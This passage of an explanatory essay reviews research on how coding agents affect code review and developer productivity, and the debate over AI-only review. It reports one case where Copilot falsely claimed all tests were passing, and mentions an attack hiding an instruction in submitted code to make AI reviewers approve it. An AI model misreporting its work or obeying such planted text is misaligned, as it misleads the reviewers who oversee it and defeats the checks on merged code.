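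Developers seem to pay more attention when approving a plan than when granting individual permissions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for individual permissions. Many of the rejections of plans were probably requests for changes, because a user who wants to revise a plan chooses "No, keep planning". Those rejections still suggest that people read plans and have opinions about them. A plan describes the work in the developer's own terms and arrives before she has turned to something else.

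However, a plan may leave out the detail that matters. The plan for the date filter might say "test the filter on a clean set of orders", which sounds like good practice. A developer could read that sentence carefully and approve it without wondering which database the agent would empty.

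## What does agent-written code do to the people who review it?

The programmer who gave the date filter to an agent knows what she wanted, but on many teams a colleague who took no part in the work must also review the change before anyone merges it, and he may have only the pull request to go on. A person who writes the code herself has usually worked out what the change should do and how it affects the existing code. An agent can produce the same code without anyone having done that work, and if the programmer doesn't do it before she asks for a review, her colleague has to.

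In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues asked reviewers how their work had changed. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had an unusually heavy review load, then surveyed 2,590 developers there in July and August 2026. The paper doesn't name the company, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft.

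Many survey questions asked whether a problem had become more or less common since colleagues began writing code with AI. Only people who had reviewed code before then could answer, and each saw only some of the questions, so most of these comparisons are based on 242 to 322 answers each. About 9% of the people invited took part, and frustrated reviewers may have been more likely to do so.

### One pull request, from author to reviewer

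Suppose the agent's pull request for the date filter changes about 80 lines in four files. The description is fluent, the tests pass, and the programmer has glanced at the page and seen that the filter works. She asks a colleague to review the pull request.

He first has to work out what the change is meant to do. The description mentions orders "between two dates" but not whether the last day counts. The agent has also added a menu for choosing a time zone, and he can't tell whether she asked for it. One of the developers interviewed often asks authors about extras like this and learns that they didn't mean to include them. In the survey, 56% agreed that they now spend more effort checking that a pull request solves the right problem, and 15% disagreed. Authors also seem to discuss designs less beforehand (44% agreed and 20% disagreed), so a reviewer may first see a design after the agent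 has built it.

Reviewers then have to decide how closely to read. Sixty percent of respondents said that overly large changes have become more common, while 13% said they have become less common. Reviewers used to save time by reading less closely when they knew the author usually wrote working code. One interviewee now reads every pull request as if an intern had written it, because reviewers can't tell from a good programmer's name how much of the change she has read.

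Next he looks for errors. Among respondents, 40% said subtly incorrect code had become more common, while 26% said it had become less common. One interviewee described an agent's fix that solved the reported problem but would have made viewing mail worse for nearly everyone. The team noticed only after merging it. The faulty date comparison would be just as easy to miss.

A reviewer who finds something odd can ask the author about it. The author can easily say whether a date range should include its last day, since that depends on what she wanted, but she may have no idea why the code filters orders in the browser and not in the database. Among respondents, 49% said that authors who couldn't explain a change had become more common, and 26% said they had become less common. One interviewee had been told, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Others described authors who passed review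 comments to an agent and sent back whatever it produced. The reviewer is then supervising the agent through its user, without being able to stop it or see what it is doing.

### More tired, and less thorough

Reviewers at the company often feel that they aren't doing the job properly. Newman and colleagues found that 47% fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often than before, while 19% did so less often. Pressure to review faster had increased for 42% and decreased for 13%. One interviewee complained about colleagues: "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Code review left 56% feeling more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed. Exchanges with authors had also come to feel less like mentoring for 62%.

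The most common change was a shift towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, which 71% reported and 14% didn't. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools now catch many of the small faults that used to take their time. Others had so much to review that they could no longer read everything. The 71% includes both groups, so it doesn't show that review has improved. A reviewer who considers only whether the orders page needs a filter and where it belongs will approve the filter that drops the last day.

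Some problems have become less common. Descriptions that lacked necessary context had become less common for 47% of respondents and more common for 20%. On balance, respondents also reported that authors less often ignored review comments (31% said less often, 24% more often), repeated the same kinds of mistakes, or seemed disrespectful of the reviewer's time. Missing evidence of testing had become more common for 34% and less common for another 34%.

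The better descriptions seem to conflict with another result. 42% of respondents said they spent extra time understanding poorly explained pull requests more often, while 25% said they did so less often. The interviews suggest this is because AI-written descriptions tend to cover what changed but leave out why, which is harder to work out from the code. The interviewees were also more negative than the survey respondents about ignored comments and repeated mistakes. They did far more reviewing than most, so these problems may be worst for the people who review the most.

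Reviewers also use AI themselves. Of the survey respondents, 82% had used it for reviewing, and those asked about its effects mostly thought it had made their reviews better (78%, against 4% who thought them worse) and faster (68% against 11%). Yet neither using AI for review nor seeing its comments on pull requests was linked to less difficulty keeping up, and people who used it reported slightly more difficulty. The tools may not be the cause, since people with too much to review have more reason to try them and might be further behind without them. But these data don't support expecting AI review to absorb the extra volume. AI comments also take time to deal with, whatever their quality. Of the respondents who had seen them on pull requests, 89% checked whether they were valid or relevant.

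### How many agent changes does anyone review?

The survey records how people feel about their work. Researchers can also count what people do on GitHub, at least in open-source projects, but the counts depend heavily on what they compare.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, though many of the projects may review few pull requests of any kind. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 28.9% of the agent-written ones and 34.5% of the human-written ones had no review. Many of the reviews came from other programs. By the paper's figures, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of agent-written pull requests and 31% of human-written ones.

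In those reviews, though, about 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Duma and colleagues counted nearly all other comments as human review, including messages that said only "thanks", so their counts probably overstate how much careful reading either kind of change received.

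Human review of agent code has become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full histories of 2,860 projects for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that these projects merged had no human review. By February 2026, the unreviewed share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady 14% for human-written pull requests. By then, the typical agent-written pull request took two to three hours to merge, up from about 20 minutes in May 2025.

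But the reviewer was often the person who had set the agent to work. Averaged across projects, she was the only human involved in 40.1% of merged agent-written pull requests, while the author was the only human in the discussion in 21.5% of human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues point out that these figures support opposite conclusions. If the agent is the author, she is an independent reviewer, and independent review has become more common. If the agent is a tool, she is checking her own work, and independent review has declined sharply. In the date filter example, she would be fairly independent of the code but not of the request. She forgot to mention the end date when she wrote the issue, so she could easily forget it again when she reads the result.

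Projects also review some agent changes more than others. Among projects that sometimes merge without review, 69% of agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects skip reviewing changes they consider less risky. A bad test can't break the orders page, but if it repeats the agent's mistake, it can mislead anyone who later reviews the filter.

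Individual reviewers seem to scrutinize agent-written code less over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of such code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they put 22% less effort into comments on particular lines. Pull requests waited 3.5 times as long for a review. The size of agents' changes stayed about the same, while approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell. The paper attributes the shift in how people reviewed agents' code to habit and a growing workload.

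This is compatible with the rise in the share of changes that get reviewed, since a team can review more changes while reading each one less closely. Reviewers may also have correctly learned which agent changes needed little attention. As with permission prompts, the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Merged without comment

In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied who accepts agents' work, using 6,819 agent-written pull requests that projects had accepted by August 2025. They divided the developers into a core group (the fifth who had done the most work on their project) and a peripheral group. Only 1,501 of the pull requests had any review comments, and about three-quarters were accepted without a developer changing the agent's code.

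Core developers were somewhat more careful than peripheral developers. When they merged work they had assigned to an agent, they ran no automated checks 11.2% of the time, compared with 19.1% for peripheral developers. They also wrote more review comments. In one case, a peripheral developer pointed out that the checks were failing. Copilot made another change and reported that all tests were passing, but they weren't. After several more rounds, the developer merged the change with two checks still failing.

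Someone may have read the code in a pull request even if it was merged without comments. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 364 merged pull requests by hand and found that 79.1% showed no round of feedback and no edits by a reviewer. Reviewers had visibly contributed to 29 of 49 pull requests from Copilot but only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Copilot's users were probably not that much more conscientious. Codex users may more often have read and corrected the work in the agent's own window before opening the pull request, which would have left no public trace.

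### What would convince a reviewer?

A survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries asked what reviewers need before they approve a change. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), each respondent answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests written mainly by AI:

| Respondents who | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
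| Approve mainly once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly once they can reason through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block the change if they can't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would stop reviewing if it was unclear who was responsible for the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

More reviewers run or inspect tests when the code is AI-written (65.0%, compared with 52.1%), but fewer accept passing tests as enough, and only 15.0% will trust AI output because its tests pass. This caution is sensible, but it gives the reviewer more work. When reviewing a colleague's code, 52.6% sometimes rely on the author's reasoning. If the code is AI-written, the reviewer often has to construct whatever part of the argument for its correctness the tests don't provide.

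Reviewers may be less strict in practice than their survey answers suggest. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label made no clear difference, but people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Reviewing also looks much more relaxed in GitHub merge records than in the survey. Respondents may have described how they think they ought to review, or the strictest reviewers may have been the most willing to respond.

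### Reviewability debt

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which reports other answers from the same researchers' survey, uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on a reviewer when a pull request looks complete but leaves its intent, scope, validation or ownership unresolved. Unlike technical debt, a much older term for shortcuts in the code that make later work harder, reviewability debt creates work immediately, for someone other than the author.

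Correct code can have a lot of reviewability debt. Suppose the date filter included the last day after all, but the pull request gave no sign that anyone had considered it. The reviewer would still have to find out how the company stores order times, read the comparison, and try an order placed late on 31 March. If the programmer had written "includes all orders on the end date" and shown the result for one such order, the reviewer could have confirmed it in a minute or two. Unfinished code can have little of this debt if its author explains clearly what it does and what she is unsure about.

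One respondent objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The team then loses 50 minutes, although the author's output goes up. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens. The concept comes from reviewers' accounts of their work, and would be more useful if someone timed reviews of the same change with and without the missing explanation.

In the survey, 64.9% of reviewers said they were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written pull request if its description was vague or generic, and 51.0% if it was very large and its author hadn't divided it up. If a change was meant to tidy the code without altering its behaviour and had passed all the checks, 52.3% would probably accept a person's version without asking for more explanation, but only 19.7% would do the same for an AI's. Rahman and colleagues caution that the wording and order of the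 questions probably exaggerated this gap.

A good description used to suggest that the author understood the change. An agent can now write one in seconds, so reviewers look for evidence that is harder to generate. When they judge an AI-written change from a newcomer, 82.4% give a lot of weight to how the person responds to the first round of feedback, while only 23.4% give a lot of weight to an active GitHub profile. Reviewers also put less effort into teaching when they suspect that the contributor isn't learning. This saves them time, but a newcomer who used AI and understood the result could lose help they need.

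### Sending the work back

Reviewers mostly want authors to do more before they ask for a review. Newman and colleagues had developers choose the two most helpful measures from a list that covered organisations and review procedures:

| Measure | Had used it or seen it used | Chose it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
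| Authors ask for review only when the change is ready, for instance when it builds | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| Authors explain how they made the change and how well they understand it | 18% | 10% |

The ranking partly reflects which measures are common. Only 18% of people had seen size limits, but 11% chose them, so most of those who had seen them may have liked them. The ranking also reflects the opinions of reviewers, who naturally favour measures that give work to someone else. Nobody tested whether the measures reduced defects or saved the team time overall. They probably do save time when a reviewer needs to know the intent of a change, because the programmer can explain in a sentence what the reviewer might need half an hour to work out.

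Newman and colleagues recommend that authors put their code through rounds of AI review before submitting it. One engineering manager already asks his team to do this and uses AI to check whether they did. These reviews should remove many simple faults, and an author who works through the comments may understand her change better. She could also hand the comments straight to her agent and learn nothing. The researchers accept that this step may not be enough to free reviewers to focus on higher-level concerns.

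Some respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues wanted rules that depended on the kind of change. Someone who submits an AI-written database query would have to show how the database would execute it and how to undo the change. A change to logins or permissions would go to the person responsible for that area. Others wanted to limit how many AI-written pull requests one contributor could have open at once, so that people would at least have to choose which ones deserved a reviewer's time.

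### Does it help to disclose AI use?

Many open-source projects have written policies on AI, and about half of these policies require contributors to disclose their use of it. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found this requirement in 51% of 118 policies. A larger study, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), found that 48.8% of 281 policies require disclosure, 4.6% explicitly don't, and the rest give no guidance.

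Disclosure rules differ between projects. The Deno project, which develops a system for running JavaScript programs, asks for the disclosure in the pull request's description. The project behind FreeCAD, a design program, also asks for it in the commit messages, where it stays in the project's history. The Linux kernel project used to ask for the name of the model, but stopped to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies". The ESLint project, which develops a tool that checks JavaScript code, says in its policy that disclosure helps maintainers review a contribution appropriately.

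Developers disagree about whether knowing that an AI wrote the code changes how they review it. One developer Newman and colleagues interviewed checks every condition in human-written code, because people make mistakes there. Another said that knowing an AI had done everything made them question whether the change was the right one at all. A third found disclosures of AI use useless in practice, and others thought it too hard to say how much of a change was "AI-authored". The label will become less informative as AI contributes to nearly all code.

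Reviewers seem to care more about whether someone will answer for the code when AI wrote it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 33.9% wanted an explicit statement that the author could explain and maintain the change when the code was AI-written, compared with 16.3% when it was human-written. Interest in a named maintainer hardly differed (12.6% for AI-written code and 13.8% for human-written code), so reviewers apparently want more than a name. For AI-written code, 35.6% also wanted a summary of which parts were generated and which were edited by hand, compared with 11.7% for human-written code.

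Rahman and colleagues therefore consider disclosure too weak by itself. They propose a "stewardship trace", a record of what the AI generated, what a person revised, which checks someone ran, which assumptions remain open and who will maintain the result. Routine changes would need only a short version. However, an agent could also write a convincing record. If they suspected a newcomer of submitting AI code and moving on, 55.6% of respondents would ask the newcomer to demonstrate an understanding of the code before anyone reviewed it. Understanding is harder to fake than a written record, although a newcomer can paste the reviewer's questions into the agent.

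## Does giving the assistant more initiative produce more finished software?

The extra reviewing could be worthwhile if teams release much more software. Demirer and colleagues used the records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare inline completion, synchronous agents and asynchronous agents. Adding the three effects together, they estimate that developers make 180% more commits but only about 30% more releases.

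### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues identified when each developer started using a tool from Microsoft's subscription and usage records, or from public traces such as an instruction file for Claude Code. They matched each adopter with a similar developer from exactly a year earlier. For example, they might pair someone who began using an agent on 10 June 2025 with someone who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024 and had recently made about as many commits. They didn't use matches from the same year, because developers who appeared not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately.

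They divided each person's weekly output by that person's earlier average, then subtracted the match's figure from the adopter's. Suppose both made four commits a week beforehand, and the adopter later makes nine while the match makes five. The adopter's output has risen by 125% and the match's by 25%, so the estimated effect is 100%. An asynchronous agent's commits are easy to identify, so Demirer and colleagues counted them separately. Their preferred results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because people often try out a new tool in a short burst of activity:

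| Weekly outcome | Inline completion | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

Adding the effects on commits from left to right gives the cumulative gains of roughly 40%, 140% and 180%. But the first effect comes from people who adopted completion in 2022, and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the total doesn't describe any one group. The 30% for releases also leaves out asynchronous agents, which can't publish a release themselves.

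People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make it look more effective than it is. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis with two products that don't use AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no clear long-run effect. Developers who adopted Docker, which packages programs so they run the same way on different machines, made 23% more commits. The timing of adoption could therefore explain part of the 109% increase for synchronous agents, but probably not most of it. In comparisons between years, anything else that made developers busier in 2025 would also look like an effect of the tools.

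The averages give every developer equal weight, however little they produce. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. With synchronous agents, the least active quarter of developers gained 217% and the most active quarter gained 62%, so total output probably grew by much less than the averages.

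The release figures cover only people who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, because a percentage gain can't be calculated from zero. Only 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters had done so. The figures therefore exclude anyone who published a first release with an agent's help. Claude Code users made 29% more releases, but for users of GitHub's synchronous agent and of Codex the change was only about 1% up or down, which could easily be chance.

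More software has reached app stores too, but people don't seem to use more new apps. Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Over 2025, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be worse, or people may have no more time than before to find and try them.

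### Why so much code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model. Each stage of the work combines the previous stage's output with more effort, much of it human. If an agent writes the date filter in ten minutes instead of half a day, a colleague still has to review it, and someone has to decide when to release it.

The benefit of faster coding depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort later. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which means code is a very poor substitute for human effort.

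With that elasticity and a fixed amount of human effort, multiplying the incoming work by A multiplies a stage's output by

1 / ∛(θ/A³ + 1 − θ)

Here θ is the weight of the incoming work. If θ is 0.5, a 1% increase in incoming work initially raises output by about 0.5%.

Suppose, for illustration, that incoming work and human effort have equal weights, and that incoming work rises to 2.8 times its old level, as commits do in the cumulative estimate. Output then rises to only about 1.24 times its old level. If incoming work became unlimited, θ/A³ would fall to zero and output would still reach only 1.26 times its old level. The 2.8-fold increase therefore achieves almost all the possible gain from writing more code, and a team would have to speed up the human work to get much more.

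Demirer and colleagues' own estimate of θ is 0.75, and in their model the gain passes through five stages between lines of code and releases. Applying the formula five times to the 228% increase in code from inline completion gives about 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. Even unlimited code would give only about 9%. Synchronous agents raised commits and pull requests by much more than the formula allows for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help with later stages, which is a reason to expect agents to increase releases more than completion does.

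The model fits the pattern well, but this is weak evidence that human review limits releases. Demirer and colleagues chose two numbers to fit five results, assumed that every stage works alike, and describe the model as "highly stylized". The ceiling on output also depends heavily on the elasticity. In the example with equal weights, unlimited code would double output if the elasticity were 0.5 and multiply it by eight if it were 0.75. The number of releases may also be a poor measure of finished work, because a team that releases once a month can put twice as many improvements into each release without releasing more often.

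Kwa (2026) is more optimistic about how much of the gain translates into finished work. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. All his economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output there. But he assumed that each line was as useful and concise as before, and agents tend to write wordier code. Kwa presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, disagree.

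### What happened at companies

Demirer and colleagues studied public projects, whereas most professional programmers write private code for an employer. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, a service for analysing the work of engineering teams, to follow hundreds of companies. These companies adopted agents at different times, partly because some took longer over security and legal approval, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at early adopters with changes at companies that adopted later or not at all. The comparison is fair only if these companies would have changed in similar ways without agents. If companies that expected to grow adopted agents sooner, the effects of agents would look larger than they were.

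Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a task-tracking system. Teams resolve an issue once they have deployed the code, so this count is a much closer measure of working software than the number of commits.

Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports results from the version dated 14 November 2026, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 companies up to August 2026. After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 44%, pull requests by 35.7%, and resolved issues by 13.7%, though the increase in resolved issues was only borderline statistically significant. Pull requests took 56.1% longer to get approved.

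An earlier version, dated August 2026, found 30% more code but no clear rise in resolved issues, and ruled out an increase above 12%. Its data ended in March. Newer agents may have helped companies finish more work in the following months, but the sample also shrank from 718 to 655 companies, so the two versions aren't directly comparable. In the August version, Chen and Stratton also checked whether companies were tackling larger issues, which would have hidden some of the progress, but the time an engineer would probably need for each issue hadn't changed.

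Companies have responded by moving people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. This should let more of the extra code through than in the weak-link example, where human effort stayed fixed. But a company can't quickly add reviewers who understand its software. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer was already familiar with the code.

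The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff had expected most teams to start approving AI-written code without reading it properly, but now thinks reviewers are catching the extra faults and sending the work back. This is plausible for these companies, but he points out that companies that pay to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most. Bug reports also miss silent defects, such as slightly low March totals in a manager's report, until someone notices them, which may never happen.

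### Too many changes, or worse ones?

Reviews could take longer because more changes arrive or because each change needs more attention. The number of changes matters, since pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, which fits what developers complained about to Newman and colleagues in interviews. But a long queue doesn't explain why reviews also took 58.5% longer once they began, or why reviewers wrote 38.6% more comments per change.

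Reviewers also requested changes more often, on about 13% of pull requests before companies adopted agents and nearly twice that share afterwards, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version. The size of pull requests didn't change significantly, so it doesn't seem to be the reason.

This suggests that the drafts were worse, but reviewers may also have become stricter. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-written commits had caused outages at their company, and that the company then required senior approval for AI-generated code. Many reviewers elsewhere say they want more evidence before approving AI-written code. Stricter reviewers could ask for more corrections even if the code were no worse.

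Separate evidence suggests that agents' drafts often need more work. METR (2025) examined agents' pull requests that had passed every human-written test, and estimated that fixing them would still take 26 minutes on average. That was about a third of the 1.3 hours the projects' own maintainers had spent on the same tasks. METR calls these estimates very rough, and agents have improved since. The result still helps explain how an agent can finish a task according to its own tests and leave a good deal of work for a person.

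Some of the additional review time probably isn't spent reading code. If reviewers had worked 58.5% longer on each pull request and reviewed 35.7% more of them, total review labour would have more than doubled, but Chen and Stratton estimate that it rose by only 43.4%. Much of the difference could be time waiting for authors to respond to comments or send corrections. If so, a poor draft can delay a change by several days even when each round of review takes only a few minutes.

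The right remedy depends on the cause. More reviewers could shorten a queue of good changes, but if the drafts are poor, it would be better for authors to check them first or submit fewer. Chen and Stratton project that software output would rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review continued at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review sped up as fast as coding. Five-year projections like these are speculative. Woodruff worries that managers will see the larger number and make review look faster by approving more changes with less scrutiny, which seems a reasonable concern.

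### Do developers know how much time they save?

METR has also tested whether AI shortens individual tasks. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. The main tool was Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), yet the developers thought AI had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

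Waiting for an assistant may feel less like work than writing code does. For students who tried the OpenHands agent, more than half of the average time per correct solution was the agent's working time. A developer who remembers mainly her own effort could believe she had finished sooner. METR hasn't shown that this is why its participants misjudged their speed, but their mistake is a good reason to distrust self-reports. METR now also runs surveys about speed, and METR (2026) warns that respondents struggle to answer complex questions about quantities accurately.

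METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

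Holding back tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI and 10% less with it. She also has one that would take 20 hours alone but two with an agent. AI cuts her total time from 40 hours to 20. If she keeps the big task out of the experiment because she might have to do it by hand, METR will measure a saving of only 10%.

Developers who worked with several agents at once also couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. When they used AI, some developers did different kinds of tasks or produced work of a different quality. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, and by more than its estimates suggest, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much. Bowley therefore objects to people citing the experiment as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

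*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. Even with assumptions chosen to favour large benefits, it estimated a speed-up of about 20%. But the calculation extrapolates from the tasks that people did submit, so it can't rule out a much larger benefit on the rest. The same problem may have affected the first trial to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI.

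### Why the results differ

METR's trial and the GitHub study can both be right, partly because they measured different things. Suppose a developer normally spends two hours on a task. With agents, she works on two tasks side by side and finishes both after two hours and 24 minutes. Each task has taken 20% longer, but doing them one after the other without agents would have taken four hours. Counting commits per week would show this gain, while timing each task from start to finish would show only the slowdown.

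The people and tasks also differed. METR's first group knew their own projects very well, so they had less to gain from help navigating unfamiliar code. Many people in the GitHub sample made less than one commit a week before adopting an agent, so a few extra commits raised their output by a large percentage. Chen and Stratton measured the average change across whole companies, including employees who rarely or never used the agents. This probably explains much of the gap between their 44% increase in code and the 741% that Demirer and colleagues found for individual users of synchronous agents.

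Selection can bias the estimates in either direction. METR's second experiment probably understated the benefit of AI because it lost some of the developers and tasks that stood to gain the most. The results from Demirer and colleagues could overstate the effect of a company giving the tools to everyone, because the people they studied had chosen to use the tools and may have been especially good at using them.

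In a field study at Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that developers run from a command line. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, developers who adopted these agents had sustained increases in merged pull requests. A merged change has at least passed the project's approval process, so this is better evidence of useful work than lines of code. But merging more changes doesn't necessarily mean that a team releases more features or that anyone has reviewed the changes carefully.

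The tools have also changed quickly. METR's first trial ended in June 2025, and the GitHub data ended in March 2026. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents started 17% of pull requests on GitHub that March and more than 40% in September. The 19% slowdown in METR's trial is therefore a poor guide to current agents. The newer figures show that agents are doing more, but they don't measure how much of that work reaches users.

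Agents seem to have increased finished work more than earlier tools did. Releases rose by 20% with synchronous agents and 10% with inline completion. At the companies Chen and Stratton studied, resolved issues rose by 13.7% with agents and hardly at all with the earlier assistants. But the agents ran on much stronger models, so the difference may not come from their greater initiative.

Early users of Claude Code provide some evidence that the model matters a lot. Their gain in commits had levelled off by the autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November. They used the same kind of synchronous agent before and after. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of initiative, researchers would have to give developers the same model as a completion tool, a chat assistant and an agent, then follow the work until it reached users.

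## Can AI reviewers, tests or proofs take over the checking?

When reviewers can't keep up with agents, a company can give the reviewers more time, ask authors for better changes, or stop requiring people to read the code. Some companies have chosen the last option. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, that doesn't let people write any of its code and also has the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

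A team at OpenAI is less strict and makes human review of pull requests optional, according to *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026). Codex checks its own changes, asks other agents to review them, and revises the code until all the reviewing agents approve. The team, which started with three engineers, had Codex write about a million lines of code in five months and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests.

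OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, takes the opposite position. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* tells developers not to deploy AI-generated code unless a person has reviewed and approved it, and not to accept an AI's approval as a substitute. In August 2026 the developers of Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, voted on eight proposals about AI. Under the winning proposal, in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), contributors should understand, review and test AI-assisted work before they submit it. Newman and colleagues list Debian alongside OWASP as requiring human review of every pull request, but the resolution only calls for contributors to check their own work and doesn't require a second person to review it.

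### The case for each side

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the fullest case against compulsory human review. Monperrus argues that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom catch deep errors in logic. When an agent produces hundreds of plausible lines, they approve the code because it looks right and the tests pass. An AI reviewer can read the whole file, the tests and the history of every function involved, for every change and at any hour. He concludes that compulsory human approval delays the work and gives the team false reassurance. He would keep it for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

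Monperrus is largely right about human reviewers. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people missed most of the silent defects. But that doesn't show that AI reviewers would catch them. He presents no new experiment, and part of his evidence is that agents can now fix more than 80% of the reported problems in a well-known benchmark. In those tasks, someone has already noticed that something is wrong, which is the hardest part of finding a silent defect.

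The best argument for human review rests on responsibility as much as on catching errors. OWASP wants every AI-assisted change to have a human owner, because a tool can't be held responsible for the harm its code does. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that StrongDM's approach disrupts the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that regulators aren't prepared for it. Human review also protects against an attack that works only on AI reviewers, in which someone could submit code with a hidden instruction to approve it. Monperrus accepts that no complete defence exists. Review also helps a team keep track of how its software works, which the developers in Newman and colleagues' study still considered important.

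However, requiring someone to review code doesn't give anyone the time to do it. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* makes this objection to Debian's resolution. When there is more code, reading and discussing it are among the first things teams cut back on.

Many organisations combine human and AI review. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers sponsored by the AI review company CodeRabbit. Of the respondents, 82% said developers still reviewed most or all AI-generated code by hand, while 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code those agents had written. If one agent writes code, another reviews it, an automated system merges it and the code then malfunctions, 48% would hold the person who requested the change accountable,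 and 14% the person who approved it.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about ordinary changes, and someone has to decide which changes are ordinary. In the same survey, 68% said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer attention. CodeRabbit's chief executive would have an engineer who knows the area review changes to payments, access rules and database structure, and says most of his company's low-risk changes get no human review. The date filter would probably count as low-risk by those criteria, and nobody would read the faulty comparison.

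### A company that moved review to AI

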